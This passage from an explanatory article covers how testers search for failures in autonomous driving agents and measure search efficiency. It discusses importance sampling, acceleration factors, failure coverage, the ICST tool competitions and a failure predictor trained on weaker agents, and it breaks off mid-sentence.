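# Finding failures in autonomous driving agents: the search methods and how their efficiency is measured

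## The task, and what random testing costs

An autonomous driving agent is software that drives a car. It takes in readings from cameras, radar and other sensors, and it controls the steering, braking and acceleration. Before it carries passengers, its developers need to know in which situations it fails, and how often. Letting it drive until something goes wrong works for an early prototype but works badly for a good agent, because serious failures are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If an agent were exactly as safe as those human drivers, a single test car running day and night at 25 miles per hour would drive for more than 400 years on average before anyone died.

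Testers respond by doing most of the driving in simulation and using search algorithms to steer the simulated tests towards failures. Researchers usually report the speed of such an algorithm relative to random testing, and a short probability calculation shows how many tests random testing needs.

### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the driving agent the tester wants to examine. It may be a single neural network, a planner (the component that picks the car's path and speed) or a complete driving stack. Testers mostly treat it as a *black box*, observing its inputs and outputs without using its inner workings. They do this because, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), methods that reason about a system's internals can prove properties of small neural networks but do not scale to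 networks with millions of weights.

A *scenario* is a driving situation, made up of the road, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other road users. Testers describe scenarios at several levels, which *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists as functional, abstract, logical and concrete. "A car cuts in on a motorway" is a functional scenario. A concrete scenario specifies every speed and distance, so that a simulator can run it. An *episode* is one run of one scenario, and a *campaign* is a series of episodes under one method and one budget. Papers use these terms differently. For example, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses "scenario" for the sequence of states a run produces and calls the input a test case.

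A *disturbance* is whatever the tester changes to provoke a failure, such as an error in a sensor reading or another car's sudden braking. The tester usually has to choose a sequence of disturbances over time, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Each sequence *x* has a probability *p*(*x*) of occurring in real traffic, which engineers set from expert judgement or estimate from driving data.

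The *simulator* then computes what happens. It typically models the vehicle under test in high detail and other road users more crudely, and a separate test manager runs and evaluates the episodes, as *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes. The last component is the *oracle*, the rule that determines whether an episode counts as a failure. Many testers count collisions. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) discusses another common choice, an out-of-bounds rule under which the car fails if it leaves its lane.

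A small experiment in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) has all these parts. The system under test was the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that sets a car's acceleration. The car it controlled had to cross a four-way intersection while a second car arrived from one of the four branches. The disturbance was random error in the second car's measured position and velocity, with four numbers at each of 23 time steps, or 92 per episode. A collision counted as failure. Running roughly 800 million random episodes took three weeks and produced about 5,000 collisions.

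Li and colleagues warn that the oracle can misjudge a car in two ways. In a false rejection, the car fails the test because of a crash it could not have avoided. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so hitting an obstacle that appears 10 metres ahead doesn't show how well it drives. In a false acceptance, the car passes a test that could not have exposed bad driving. For example, a car that reaches a green light at a speed that needs no change passes whether it was driving properly or recklessly. Failure counts and failure probabilities therefore hold only for the oracle used to obtain them.

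### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a testing algorithm. *Falsification* means finding any disturbance sequence *x* that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*). *Failure probability estimation* means estimating how often the system fails when *x* follows its real-world distribution, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing sequences.

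In the intersection example, a falsification algorithm succeeds if it finds any collision, even one that requires a sensor error larger than any working sensor would make. Under the bell-shaped noise that Wang and colleagues assumed, the most likely failure is the collision that needs the smallest errors overall. The failure probability is a single number that doesn't describe any particular failure.

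These tasks are easy to confuse, but solving one does not solve the others. An algorithm can find a thousand crashes even if crashes are rare. The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk if thousands of others are nearly as likely. An engineer who knows only that the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 does not know what to repair. The car industry makes a similar distinction. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in one scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system imposes on society.

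Researchers judge each task by its own metric, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains, so a method can excel at one task and do poorly at another. Some researchers now pursue a broader aim. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model on the whole distribution of failures, arguing that a set of individual crashes may miss entire kinds of failure.

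### Waiting for a failure, and measuring its probability

Random testing, or Monte Carlo testing, draws episodes from the ordinary distribution of conditions and counts the failures. Suppose each episode fails with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that *n* episodes all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs that number to fall to 0.05:

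*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. With *p* = 1 in 10,000, it gives about 30,000 episodes. The average wait for a failure is 1/*p*, or 10,000 episodes, but this is a poor figure for planning because 37% of campaigns of that length would find no failures.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to miles instead of episodes. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

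Measuring *p* costs far more than seeing one failure. The tester's estimate is the number of failures divided by *n*, and what matters is its error relative to *p*, since being off by 1 in 1,000 is useless when the truth is 1 in 10,000. For one random episode the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), a quantity that *Safe Start* (2026) calls the relative error and that blows up as *p* shrinks. Averaging over *n* episodes divides it by √*n*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so an estimate to within 30% requires

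1.96 × √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) = 0.3, which gives *n* ≈ (1.96/0.3)²/*p* ≈ 43/*p*

The tester has to collect about 43 failures, however rare they are. If 1 in 10,000 episodes ends in failure, that takes about 430,000 episodes. At a minute of computing per episode, one machine would need about 300 days.

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of episodes needed. Kalra and Paddock use a margin of 20% instead of 30%, which requires 96 failures. At the human fatality rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for their hundred cars. If an agent becomes ten times safer, measuring its failure rate to the same relative margin takes ten times as many episodes.

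### What zero failures show

The 3/*p* formula also works in reverse. If *n* random episodes produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial. After 30,000 episodes without a failure, the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, because an agent with a failure probability that high or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of completing them all without failing.

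A clean record does not show that *p* is zero, and it gives little information about how far below the limit *p* is. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes gets through 30,000 without a failure about 74% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion nearly always does. After only 1,000 clean episodes, a failure probability of 3 in 1,000 is still plausible.

Corso and colleagues offer a different bound for the zero-failure case, based on Hoeffding's inequality. It is valid but much looser, because it doesn't account for the small variance of rare events. Reaching the same limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 184 million failure-free episodes, compared with 30,000 under the exact calculation.

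All of this assumes that the episodes come from ordinary traffic, that the software stays the same throughout, and that one result does not depend on another. Real testing can break these assumptions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that an example calculation in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, makes the equivalent assumptions about test driving, namely that events occur at a constant rate and independently of each other. In the Bayesian analysis of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence in a safety target even as failure-free runs accumulate. The number of miles needed in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also depends on how much confidence simulation and design checks had already provided.

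*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors who read "no events" to ask how thorough the detection was. The same applies to driving tests, where detection depends on the oracle, the check that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. When a search algorithm finds no failures, the result is even harder to interpret, because its episodes did not come from ordinary traffic and the 3/*n* limit does not apply to them. The survey team's article for the Stanford AI Lab leaves open how sure anyone can be of a system's safety after such a search.

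### Importance sampling

Nearly all drives in random testing are uneventful. *Importance sampling* tests dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur, then adjusts the estimated failure probability to account for this. Suppose an agent fails only in heavy rain, 1% of drives take place in heavy rain, and the agent fails in 1% of those. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

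If the tester now simulates heavy rain in half of all episodes, the chance of a failure per episode rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the average wait falls from 10,000 episodes to 200. But the raw failure rate is now 50 times the true rate. To correct for this, the tester weights each rainy episode by the real frequency of heavy rain divided by its frequency in testing, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 50 failures occur in 10,000 episodes, and each counts as 0.02 of a failure, which gives one weighted failure in 10,000, the true probability. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repeated campaigns.

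| What the tester wants | Random testing | Heavy rain in half the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, on average | 10,000 episodes | 200 episodes |
| A 95% chance of at least one failure | about 30,000 | about 600 |
| The failure probability to within 30% | about 430,000 | about 8,500 |

Each row shows a roughly 50-fold saving, a ratio that testers call the *acceleration factor*. The weights matter only in the last row, and someone who only wants to see a failure can ignore them.

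The example assumes that the tester knew about the rain. Had the tester guessed wrong and simulated heavy rain in only 0.1% of episodes, each rainy episode would carry a weight of 10 and failures would turn up once in 100,000 episodes. The estimate would still be unbiased, but most campaigns of ordinary length would report a failure rate of zero, and a few would report one that was far too high. Corso and colleagues therefore treat large weights as a warning sign. The tester must also leave some chance of testing every condition in which failures occur. If the tester never simulates dry weather, the estimate will miss any failure that happens only on dry roads.

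In theory, the perfect choice is to draw only failing episodes, each in proportion to its real probability. The estimate would then have no random error, but the tester would already need to know the failure probability and every way the agent can fail. Practical methods therefore try to learn an approximation from the failures and near-failures found during testing.

### Why testers add a score

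A search algorithm can learn from near-failures only if it can recognise them, and a pass-or-fail oracle doesn't distinguish them from other passes. If 9,999 of 10,000 episodes return "pass", the algorithm has no basis for preferring one of those episodes to another, so the search landscape is flat except at the rare failures. Ordinary software testing has the same problem. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) traces most flat regions there to true-or-false flags and similar checks in the code.

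Testers therefore add a continuous score. The simplest is the minimum distance between the car and anything it might hit during the episode. An episode in which the car came within half a metre of an obstacle then ranks as more promising than one in which it stayed ten metres away, though both passed, and the algorithm can try small changes to the closer one. *Time to collision* also accounts for speed, by dividing the gap between two vehicles by the speed at which it is closing. A 20-metre gap gives 2 seconds if it closes at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds if it closes at 1 metre per second, although the distance is the same. For more complicated rules, testers can write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and compute its *robustness*, a number that shrinks as the car comes closer to breaking the rule and turns negative once it has.

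Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, compare searches with and without such a score. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. With a penalty based on the final distance between the two, all three of their search algorithms found collisions quickly. Without the distance term, deep reinforcement learning (a neural network trained by trial and error) found none in 100 rounds of training. When they also divided each episode into twice as many time steps, a tree search that had found collisions until then found none either, and only an algorithm built for problems with sparse rewards still succeeded. The versions without the distance term also started the pedestrian farther away, which made a collision harder to cause, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference.

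A score can also mislead because it measures closeness to failure indirectly. Cars in neighbouring lanes, for example, often pass within a metre of each other without danger. *SafePlanner* (2026), a testing tool that scores average distance to other vehicles, acknowledges that distance and hazard may not be linearly related, and adds the car's position and angle in its lane to the score. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) bases its score on the time by which vehicles miss each other, combining the average over all conflicts in an episode with the value for the most dangerous one. The choice of score affects results. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), ranking moments by proximity alone found failures less efficiently than using a fuller risk score, on both driving systems tested.

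## How detection efficiency is measured

The field has not agreed on a common measure for comparing how efficiently search algorithms find failures. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and compiled a wide range of metrics and benchmarks. Most measures divide what the tester found by the resources the tester used. The ranking of two methods can change depending on which findings and resources the tester counts.

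### Time to first failure, failure rate and cost per failure

*Time to first failure* is the number of episodes, simulation steps or hours a method uses before the system under test first fails. It suits falsification, where a single failure is enough. It favours methods that need little preparation, and it does not measure what happens after the first failure. Because it is based on one event, it also depends heavily on luck.

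Efficiency comparisons depend on whether testing effort is measured in episodes, simulation steps or hours. A crash usually ends an episode early, so a method that causes many crashes runs shorter episodes than random testing does. Counting episodes ignores this reduction in simulation. Counting simulation steps includes it but leaves out the computation that the search algorithm itself needs, for instance to update a neural network between episodes. Measuring hours accounts for both, but the result depends on the hardware.

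The *failure rate of a campaign* is the number of failures divided by the number of episodes. It favours methods that keep testing similar scenarios once they have found a failure. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) describes the extreme case, a generator that outputs the same failing test every time. Its failure rate is 100%, but the tester learns nothing after the first episode.

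*Cost per failure* is the total time or money spent divided by the number of failures. It is more useful for planning a budget, and a later section describes tests of a commercial truck planner that use a version of it. Repeated copies of one failure lower it, just as they raise the failure rate. It also falls as a campaign gets longer, because the time or money spent on preparation is spread over more failures.

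### Acceleration factors and the precision of an estimate

An acceleration factor is the number of episodes random testing needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the search method needs to reach the same result. The factor means little unless the tester specifies the result, which may be a first failure or an estimate of the failure probability to a given precision.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, express that precision as the *relative half-width*, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. The previous section's estimate to within 30% has a relative half-width of 0.3. Under importance sampling, the number of tests needed to reach a relative half-width β is

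*n* ≥ (*z*²/β²) × (*s*/*p*)²

where *p* is the failure probability, *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted results and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The measure therefore favours methods whose failures all carry similar weights. A search that does not record how likely it was to choose each test has no weights, so it cannot use this measure at all.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared the number of simulated motorway tests needed in ordinary traffic with the number needed in adversarial traffic, where the other cars drove normally most of the time but sometimes made a dangerous move. To reach a relative half-width of 0.3, a car that followed hand-written driving rules needed 43.9 million tests in ordinary traffic and 87,400 in adversarial traffic, an acceleration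 factor of about 500. A car trained by reinforcement learning needed 141 million and 23,200, a factor of about 6,000. The method and the road were the same for both cars, so a single factor does not describe the method's efficiency.

The trained car crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests. In ordinary traffic it crashed about once in 6.2 million tests of the same length, so crashes were some 285,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic. This ratio badly overstates the speed-up in measuring risk, because crashes carry different weights in the estimate and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate it.

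Even the factor of 6,000 is uncertain. Feng and colleagues also report averages over ten repeats. For the trained car, these range from 2,270 to 9,400 tests, depending on one setting of the method, which implies a factor of 15,000 to 62,000. For the rule-based car, using the averages lowers the factor from 500 to between 240 and 390.

A reported speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the system under test. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an estimate with a relative half-width of 0.2 took 190,000 tests from ordinary driving, 2,090 tests from a premade library of critical scenarios, and 121 tests from a library that adapted to the car. Measured by number of tests, the adaptive library was thus 1,570 times faster than random testing and 17 times faster than the premade library, the best existing alternative in the experiment. Its advantage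 grew as the required precision increased. Zhao and colleagues report 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles driven for conflicts, crashes and injuries in one situation, where another car cuts in. These speedups are not directly comparable with one another.

### Likely, distinct and valid failures

The measures so far treat every failure as equally useful, apart from the weights in a probability estimate. One correction is to report the *likelihood* of the failures found, meaning the probability *p*(*x*) of the disturbances that caused them. If the disturbances at each time step are independent, their probabilities multiply, so testers usually add logarithms instead:

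log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ)

A tester may report the highest or the average likelihood of the failures found. Both measures favour failures that real traffic could plausibly produce. Zhao and colleagues object to worst-case searches because the worst case may almost never occur, so it may be an unfair basis for comparing two designs. However, the likelihoods depend on the assumed model of traffic or sensor noise, and long episodes tend to score lower than short ones because their likelihood is the product of more probabilities.

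Another correction is to count *failure modes*, groups of failures with the same pattern or cause. For example, Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 in objects that did not affect how the car under test drove.

Counting failure modes favours methods that spread out, but the count depends on how the tester separates one mode from another. The same problem arises in *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found that common rules for identifying "unique" crashes can greatly over-count the underlying bugs, and can also hide bugs by grouping unrelated crashes together.

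The count also doesn't reflect how evenly the failures are spread across modes. Ecologists measure how evenly individuals are spread across species with Shannon's index, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of individuals that belong to species *i*. Dividing the index by the logarithm of the number of species puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The same measure works for failures, with modes in place of species. A campaign with five failures in each of six modes scores 1, while a campaign with 25 failures in one mode and one in each of five others scores 0.40, although both found six modes.

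Many testers measure how diverse their tests are, hoping that varied tests uncover varied failures. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) examined whether diversity measures correlate with the number of bugs found in autonomous driving. The established measures they tried, including Shannon's index, correlated weakly, inconsistently or not at all, while their own measure correlated strongly. They built it from the features that best separate failing tests from passing ones, which may explain part of its success.

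*Failure coverage* compares methods with each other. The tester pools the failures of all methods, sorts them into clusters with an algorithm, and counts the clusters in which each method has at least one failure:

failure coverage = clusters the method hit ÷ all clusters

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) compared four tools by failure rate, coverage and number of failures. The tools tested a chatbot that answers drivers' questions about the car's manual, and an answer counted as a failure if it left out a safety warning. A different tool won on each measure. Exida had the highest failure rate, at 57%, and ATLAS had the highest coverage, at 83%. CRISP found the most failures, 898, although it had the lowest failure rate. The random baseline, which asked a language model for questions about randomly chosen warnings, averaged 85% coverage over the eight configurations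 in the results table, slightly more than any of the tools.

Random testing does well on coverage because a method needs only one failure per cluster. Coverage also depends on which tools compete. If another tool enters and finds ten new clusters, the coverage of every other tool falls. A failure mode that every tool missed does not lower any tool's coverage.

Some failures should not count at all, because the car could not have avoided the crash or because the simulator caused it. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in computer-generated worlds, defines the *share of valid failures* as

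valid failures ÷ (valid failures + invalid cases)

where the invalid cases include simulator errors, implausible scenarios and scenarios that did not match the tester's request. This share favours careful methods, and a tester can raise it by sticking to a few safe and familiar failures. *WM-Cov* therefore pairs it with coverage, in requested, realised and valid forms that a later section explains.

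Excluding accidents caused by other vehicles can greatly change a method's measured efficiency. According to Li and colleagues, analysts who examined 192 accidents from the tool AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 of them to other vehicles. That leaves 41 that were the tested car's fault, so the search effort per accident is 4.7 times as high when only those are counted. For DriveFuzz, the analysts attributed 10 of 31 accidents to other vehicles. In a simpler method, where the other cars started at random positions and held a constant speed, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

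### Two methods with ten hours each

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ. Methods A and B each have 10 hours to test the same car, and each runs 100 episodes an hour, including during any training. A trains for the first 5 hours and first makes the car fail at hour 3. After training, it gets 450 failures in 500 episodes, all of the same failure mode. B needs no training, first makes the car fail after 20 minutes, and gets 30 failures in 1,000 episodes, across six modes. Random testing of this car finds one failure in 10,000 episodes on average.

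| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first failure | 3 hours | 20 minutes | B |
| Time to first failure, clock started after training | about 40 seconds | 20 minutes | A |
| Acceleration factor for the first failure | about 33 | about 300 | B |
| The same factor, training left out | about 9,000 | about 300 | A |
| Failure rate of the campaign | 90% | 3% | A |
| Time per failure, training included | 80 seconds | 20 minutes | A |
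| Failure modes | 1 | 6 | B |
| Failure coverage, if B also found A's mode | 17% | 100% | B |
| Failure coverage, if B missed A's mode | 14% | 86% | B |

Method A finds failures 9,000 times faster than random testing, but it takes nine times as long as B to find its first one. An engineer who wants to repair the car would probably choose B, since most of A's 450 failures are repeats.

The remaining measures need more information than these counts provide. Suppose A's mode, which B missed, accounts for half of all failures in ordinary traffic, while B's six modes together account for 1%. Then A found the more likely failure, and repairing it would improve safety far more. Validity could reverse the ranking again. If A's failures all consist of another car ramming the tested car from behind, A's share of valid failures drops from 100% to zero.

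Both methods would need weights to estimate the failure probability. If A had them, its relative half-width could be very small, because 450 similar failures may have similar weights. The estimate would still leave out every mode that A never visited, and the narrow interval wouldn't reflect this omission because it measures only how closely the sampled results agree.

### The ICST tool competitions

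Published comparisons rarely use the same car, simulator and budget. Contests do, so the self-driving track of the competition at ICST 2025, a software testing conference, is a useful check on the measures. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, gave five tools a set of road tests that had already been run in simulation. The tools selected from these tests rather than generating new ones, so the organisers only had to look up whether each chosen test had failed.

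The tests came in 36 collections, 32,580 tests in all, each collection with its own combination of test generator, driving settings and oracle. Every tool received 80% of a collection to prepare itself and then selected from the remaining 20%. As a baseline, a random selector picked each test with a probability of one half. These are the averages over the 36 collections:

| Tool | Simulation time per failure | Failures per selected test | Tests selected | Set-up time (seconds) | Selection time (seconds) |
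|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 65.39 | 0.80 | 68 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| DRVN | 72.96 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.56 | 10.49 |
| Graph Selector | 115.92 | 0.54 | 72 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DETOUR | 124.37 | 0.47 | 68 | 61.77 | 15.67 |
| CertiFail | 129.45 | 0.52 | 48 | 0.27 | 2.79 |
| Random selection | 156.23 | 0.38 | 88 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

ITS4SDC scored best on both efficiency measures, needing less than half as much simulation time per failure as random selection. DETOUR and CertiFail rank in opposite order on the two measures. The gains are small compared with acceleration factors in the thousands, but factors that large are possible only where failures are rare. Here, 38% of randomly chosen tests failed, so even a perfect selector could raise the share of failures only 2.6-fold.

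DRVN selected about a fifth as many tests as the winner, ITS4SDC, and a similar share of them failed. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 10 failures per collection for DRVN and 55 for ITS4SDC. The contest did not measure how many failing tests a tool missed, so it did not penalize tools for selecting few tests.

The set-up times are also not directly comparable. DETOUR took about a minute because it trained a model during the contest, whereas DRVN's half a second excludes the time its developers had spent training its model beforehand.

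The organisers also measured diversity and found no clear sign that it differed between tools. Their measure may have missed a difference, because it was the average curvature of the selected roads, and a set of identical roads can have the same average as a varied one. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which tools generated tests for two driving agents and were judged on both the failures and the diversity of the failing tests.

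For 2026 the ICST organisers changed the task. Tools now had to put all the tests in order, with those likely to fail at the front. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, scored the orderings by the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. With *n* tests, of which *m* fail:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests)/(*n* × *m*) + 1/(2*n*)

If 2 of 10 tests fail and the tool puts them first and second, the score is 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90. If it puts them last, the score is 0.10, and a random order averages 0.50. A second version of the score uses simulation time instead of position, because some tests run much longer than others.

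A tool called RoadFury had the highest average APFD, 0.80, followed by EagleSemble with 0.78, RTE4SDC with 0.77 and KSERESNET with 0.62. EagleSemble was the fastest to the first failure, at 46 seconds of simulation time, followed by RTE4SDC at 48 and RoadFury at 52. A random order took 146 seconds.

EagleSemble returned a valid ordering in only 521 of 3,600 attempts (14.5%), and its averages leave out the failed attempts. If a tester had used a random order whenever EagleSemble failed, the resulting APFD would have been about 0.54, well below KSERESNET's 0.62. The only entrant in a sister contest that year, ITEP4SDC, beat random ordering when it worked, but it also failed in most attempts. Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, counted 35,659 failures and 5,941 successes.

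### What to include in the cost

A fair comparison counts everything the tester had to do for each method before and during the campaign, including training, tuning, set-up and runs that produced nothing usable. The baseline should get the same budget and hardware.

Training is the largest hidden use of time, but it can save time overall. In the example above, A takes 40 seconds per failure once trained, and B takes 20 minutes. Even with its 5 hours of training included, A is faster than B after about 16 failures, if all failures are equally useful. If A has to train again for each new version of the driving software, it needs another 5 hours each time. A report should therefore give the training time separately and state how often training has to be repeated.

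In the motorway experiment of Feng and colleagues, the measured saving depends heavily on whether preparation time is counted. For the trained car, random testing took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores, while the adversarial tests at their best setting took 4 seconds, a 57,000-fold saving. But the method first had to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Including that time reduces the saving to about 190-fold in elapsed time, or about 17,000-fold in processor time if the desktop used four cores. The tester can also reuse what the method learned for another car, as Feng and colleagues did, so counting all the learning time in one campaign may understate the saving. All three figures are defensible, provided the report explains what each includes.

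*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* sets a better example by including preparation in the test count for its adaptive library. Of the 121 tests, only 21 belong to the final evaluation. Counting those 21 alone would have raised the efficiency gain over random testing from a factor of about 1,570 to about 9,000.

The testing done during tuning is easier to overlook. A developer who tries 20 settings and reports the best one has run 20 campaigns. The best setting also may not carry over to a different car. In the motorway experiment, it differed between the two cars, and the compromise setting that Feng and colleagues recommend would have taken 2.6 times as many tests on the trained car as that car's best setting.

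The total should also include staff time, including the hours people spend separating valid failures from invalid ones. For AV-Fuzzer, people had to review all 192 accidents to find the 41 valid ones.

### Repeated runs and statistical tests

Most search algorithms make random choices, so the same method gives different results each time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, conclude that comparing such algorithms requires many runs and rigorous statistical tests. If each episode of Method B in the example fails independently with a 3% chance, the first failure comes after 33 episodes on average. In 95% of campaigns, it comes between the 1st episode and about the 120th, which takes between 36 seconds and over an hour. With only one campaign per method, the slower of two methods could easily look faster.

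Fuzzing researchers have the same problem and have developed conventions for handling it. *SoK* (2024), a review of how they evaluate their tools, cites a guideline to run enough trials for a statistical test, such as 30. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the two methods were equally good. A common choice is the Mann-Whitney U-test, which ranks the results of all runs together and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. It doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve, which matters because waiting times are usually lopsided.

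Which method appears best can depend on the number of trials. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the fuzzers AFL and Fairfuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast after 10 trials, but all three performed equally well after 30. The ranking also changed with the choice of programs to test. When computing time is short, the paper recommends running more trials rather than longer ones.

With enough runs, even a trivial advantage produces a small p-value, so researchers also report an *effect size*, which measures how large the difference is. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, mentions Â₁₂, the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.50 means no difference. If each method has 30 runs, there are 900 pairs, and a method that wins 540 of them with no ties scores 0.60.

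Leaving out runs that find no failure makes a method look faster than it is. If a method finds a failure within 10 minutes in half its runs and nothing in the other half, its average without the empty runs is at most 10 minutes. When ranking runs by speed, the tester can instead place the empty runs last and report how many there were.

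## A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

When nearly every episode passes, either near-crashes or earlier failures can guide the search. An agent that learns to drive by trial and error fails often early in training and rarely by the end, and its developers can log every episode. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used such logs to predict where the finished agent would fail. Several later tools for testing reinforcement-learning agents build on their idea.

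### What the predictor learns

The tester chooses a starting condition *x*, such as the shape of a race track, and lets the agent drive. The outcome can vary between runs with the same *x*, because the agent or the simulator may behave randomly. The *failure probability predictor* is a neural network *f*(*x*) that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from *x*. Scoring a track with the network takes far less time than simulating a drive, so the tester can score thousands of tracks and simulate only those with the highest scores.

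The usual way to train such a network would be to run the finished agent from many random starting conditions and record which episodes fail. This requires many failures. After about 300,000 training episodes, one of the systems in the paper, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. A million test episodes would produce about nine falls, hardly enough to learn from. A tester who could run a million episodes also wouldn't need a predictor to find a first failure.

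Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the network on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Each record in the training log contains the starting condition, the outcome, and a description θ of the agent at that moment. θ covers how far training had progressed and, where it applies, how much random noise the training software added to the agent's actions to make it explore. They discarded the beginning of the log, when the agent failed almost regardless of the track. For the driving agent, they kept the last 150,000 of roughly 270,000 episodes.

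A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(θ)

where *g* is the difficulty of the track and *h* is the weakness of the agent. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its episodes supply failures for learning *g* 100 times as fast. The value of *h* for the finished agent remains hard to learn, but an error in it multiplies every prediction by the same number and leaves the ranking of tracks unchanged. For finding failures, only the ranking matters.

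### Five episodes instead of a thousand

To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks, scores them all, and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent passes, the tester draws 1,000 new tracks and repeats the process. Drawing new tracks each time keeps the search from getting stuck on one that the predictor wrongly rated as the most dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, it would be fastest to run the single most dangerous track repeatedly. The number of candidates matters less than the predictor, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 cut the median wait for a failure from 23 episodes to 5, and 10,000 candidates cut it to 3.

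The driving experiment used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The agent drove alone, received 15 numbers describing its position, speed and the nearby track, and failed if it hit a wall. Uesato and colleagues tested five separately trained agents.

| | Random testing | Predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, median agent | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Episodes to a failure, range over the agents | 200 to 2,700 | 3 to 11 | 65 to 250 |
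| Time to a failure, median agent | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes | about 150 |
| The same, with 5 minutes of predictor training | 2.7 hours | 6.1 minutes | 27 |

The fall from 198 to 27 applies only to the first failure, since each further one costs about a minute.

These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the log. Excluding it is reasonable for a developer, who has to train the agent anyway, but an outside tester who receives only the finished agent would have to train a similar one before using the method. In this experiment, training took four hours on 100 processors and a graphics card. Counting that training, random testing would have needed less computation to find one failure.

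### Why the square root

The same predictor can help measure the failure probability by importance sampling. The tester then has to decide how often to run each starting condition. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate has the smallest variance when the tester draws conditions with density

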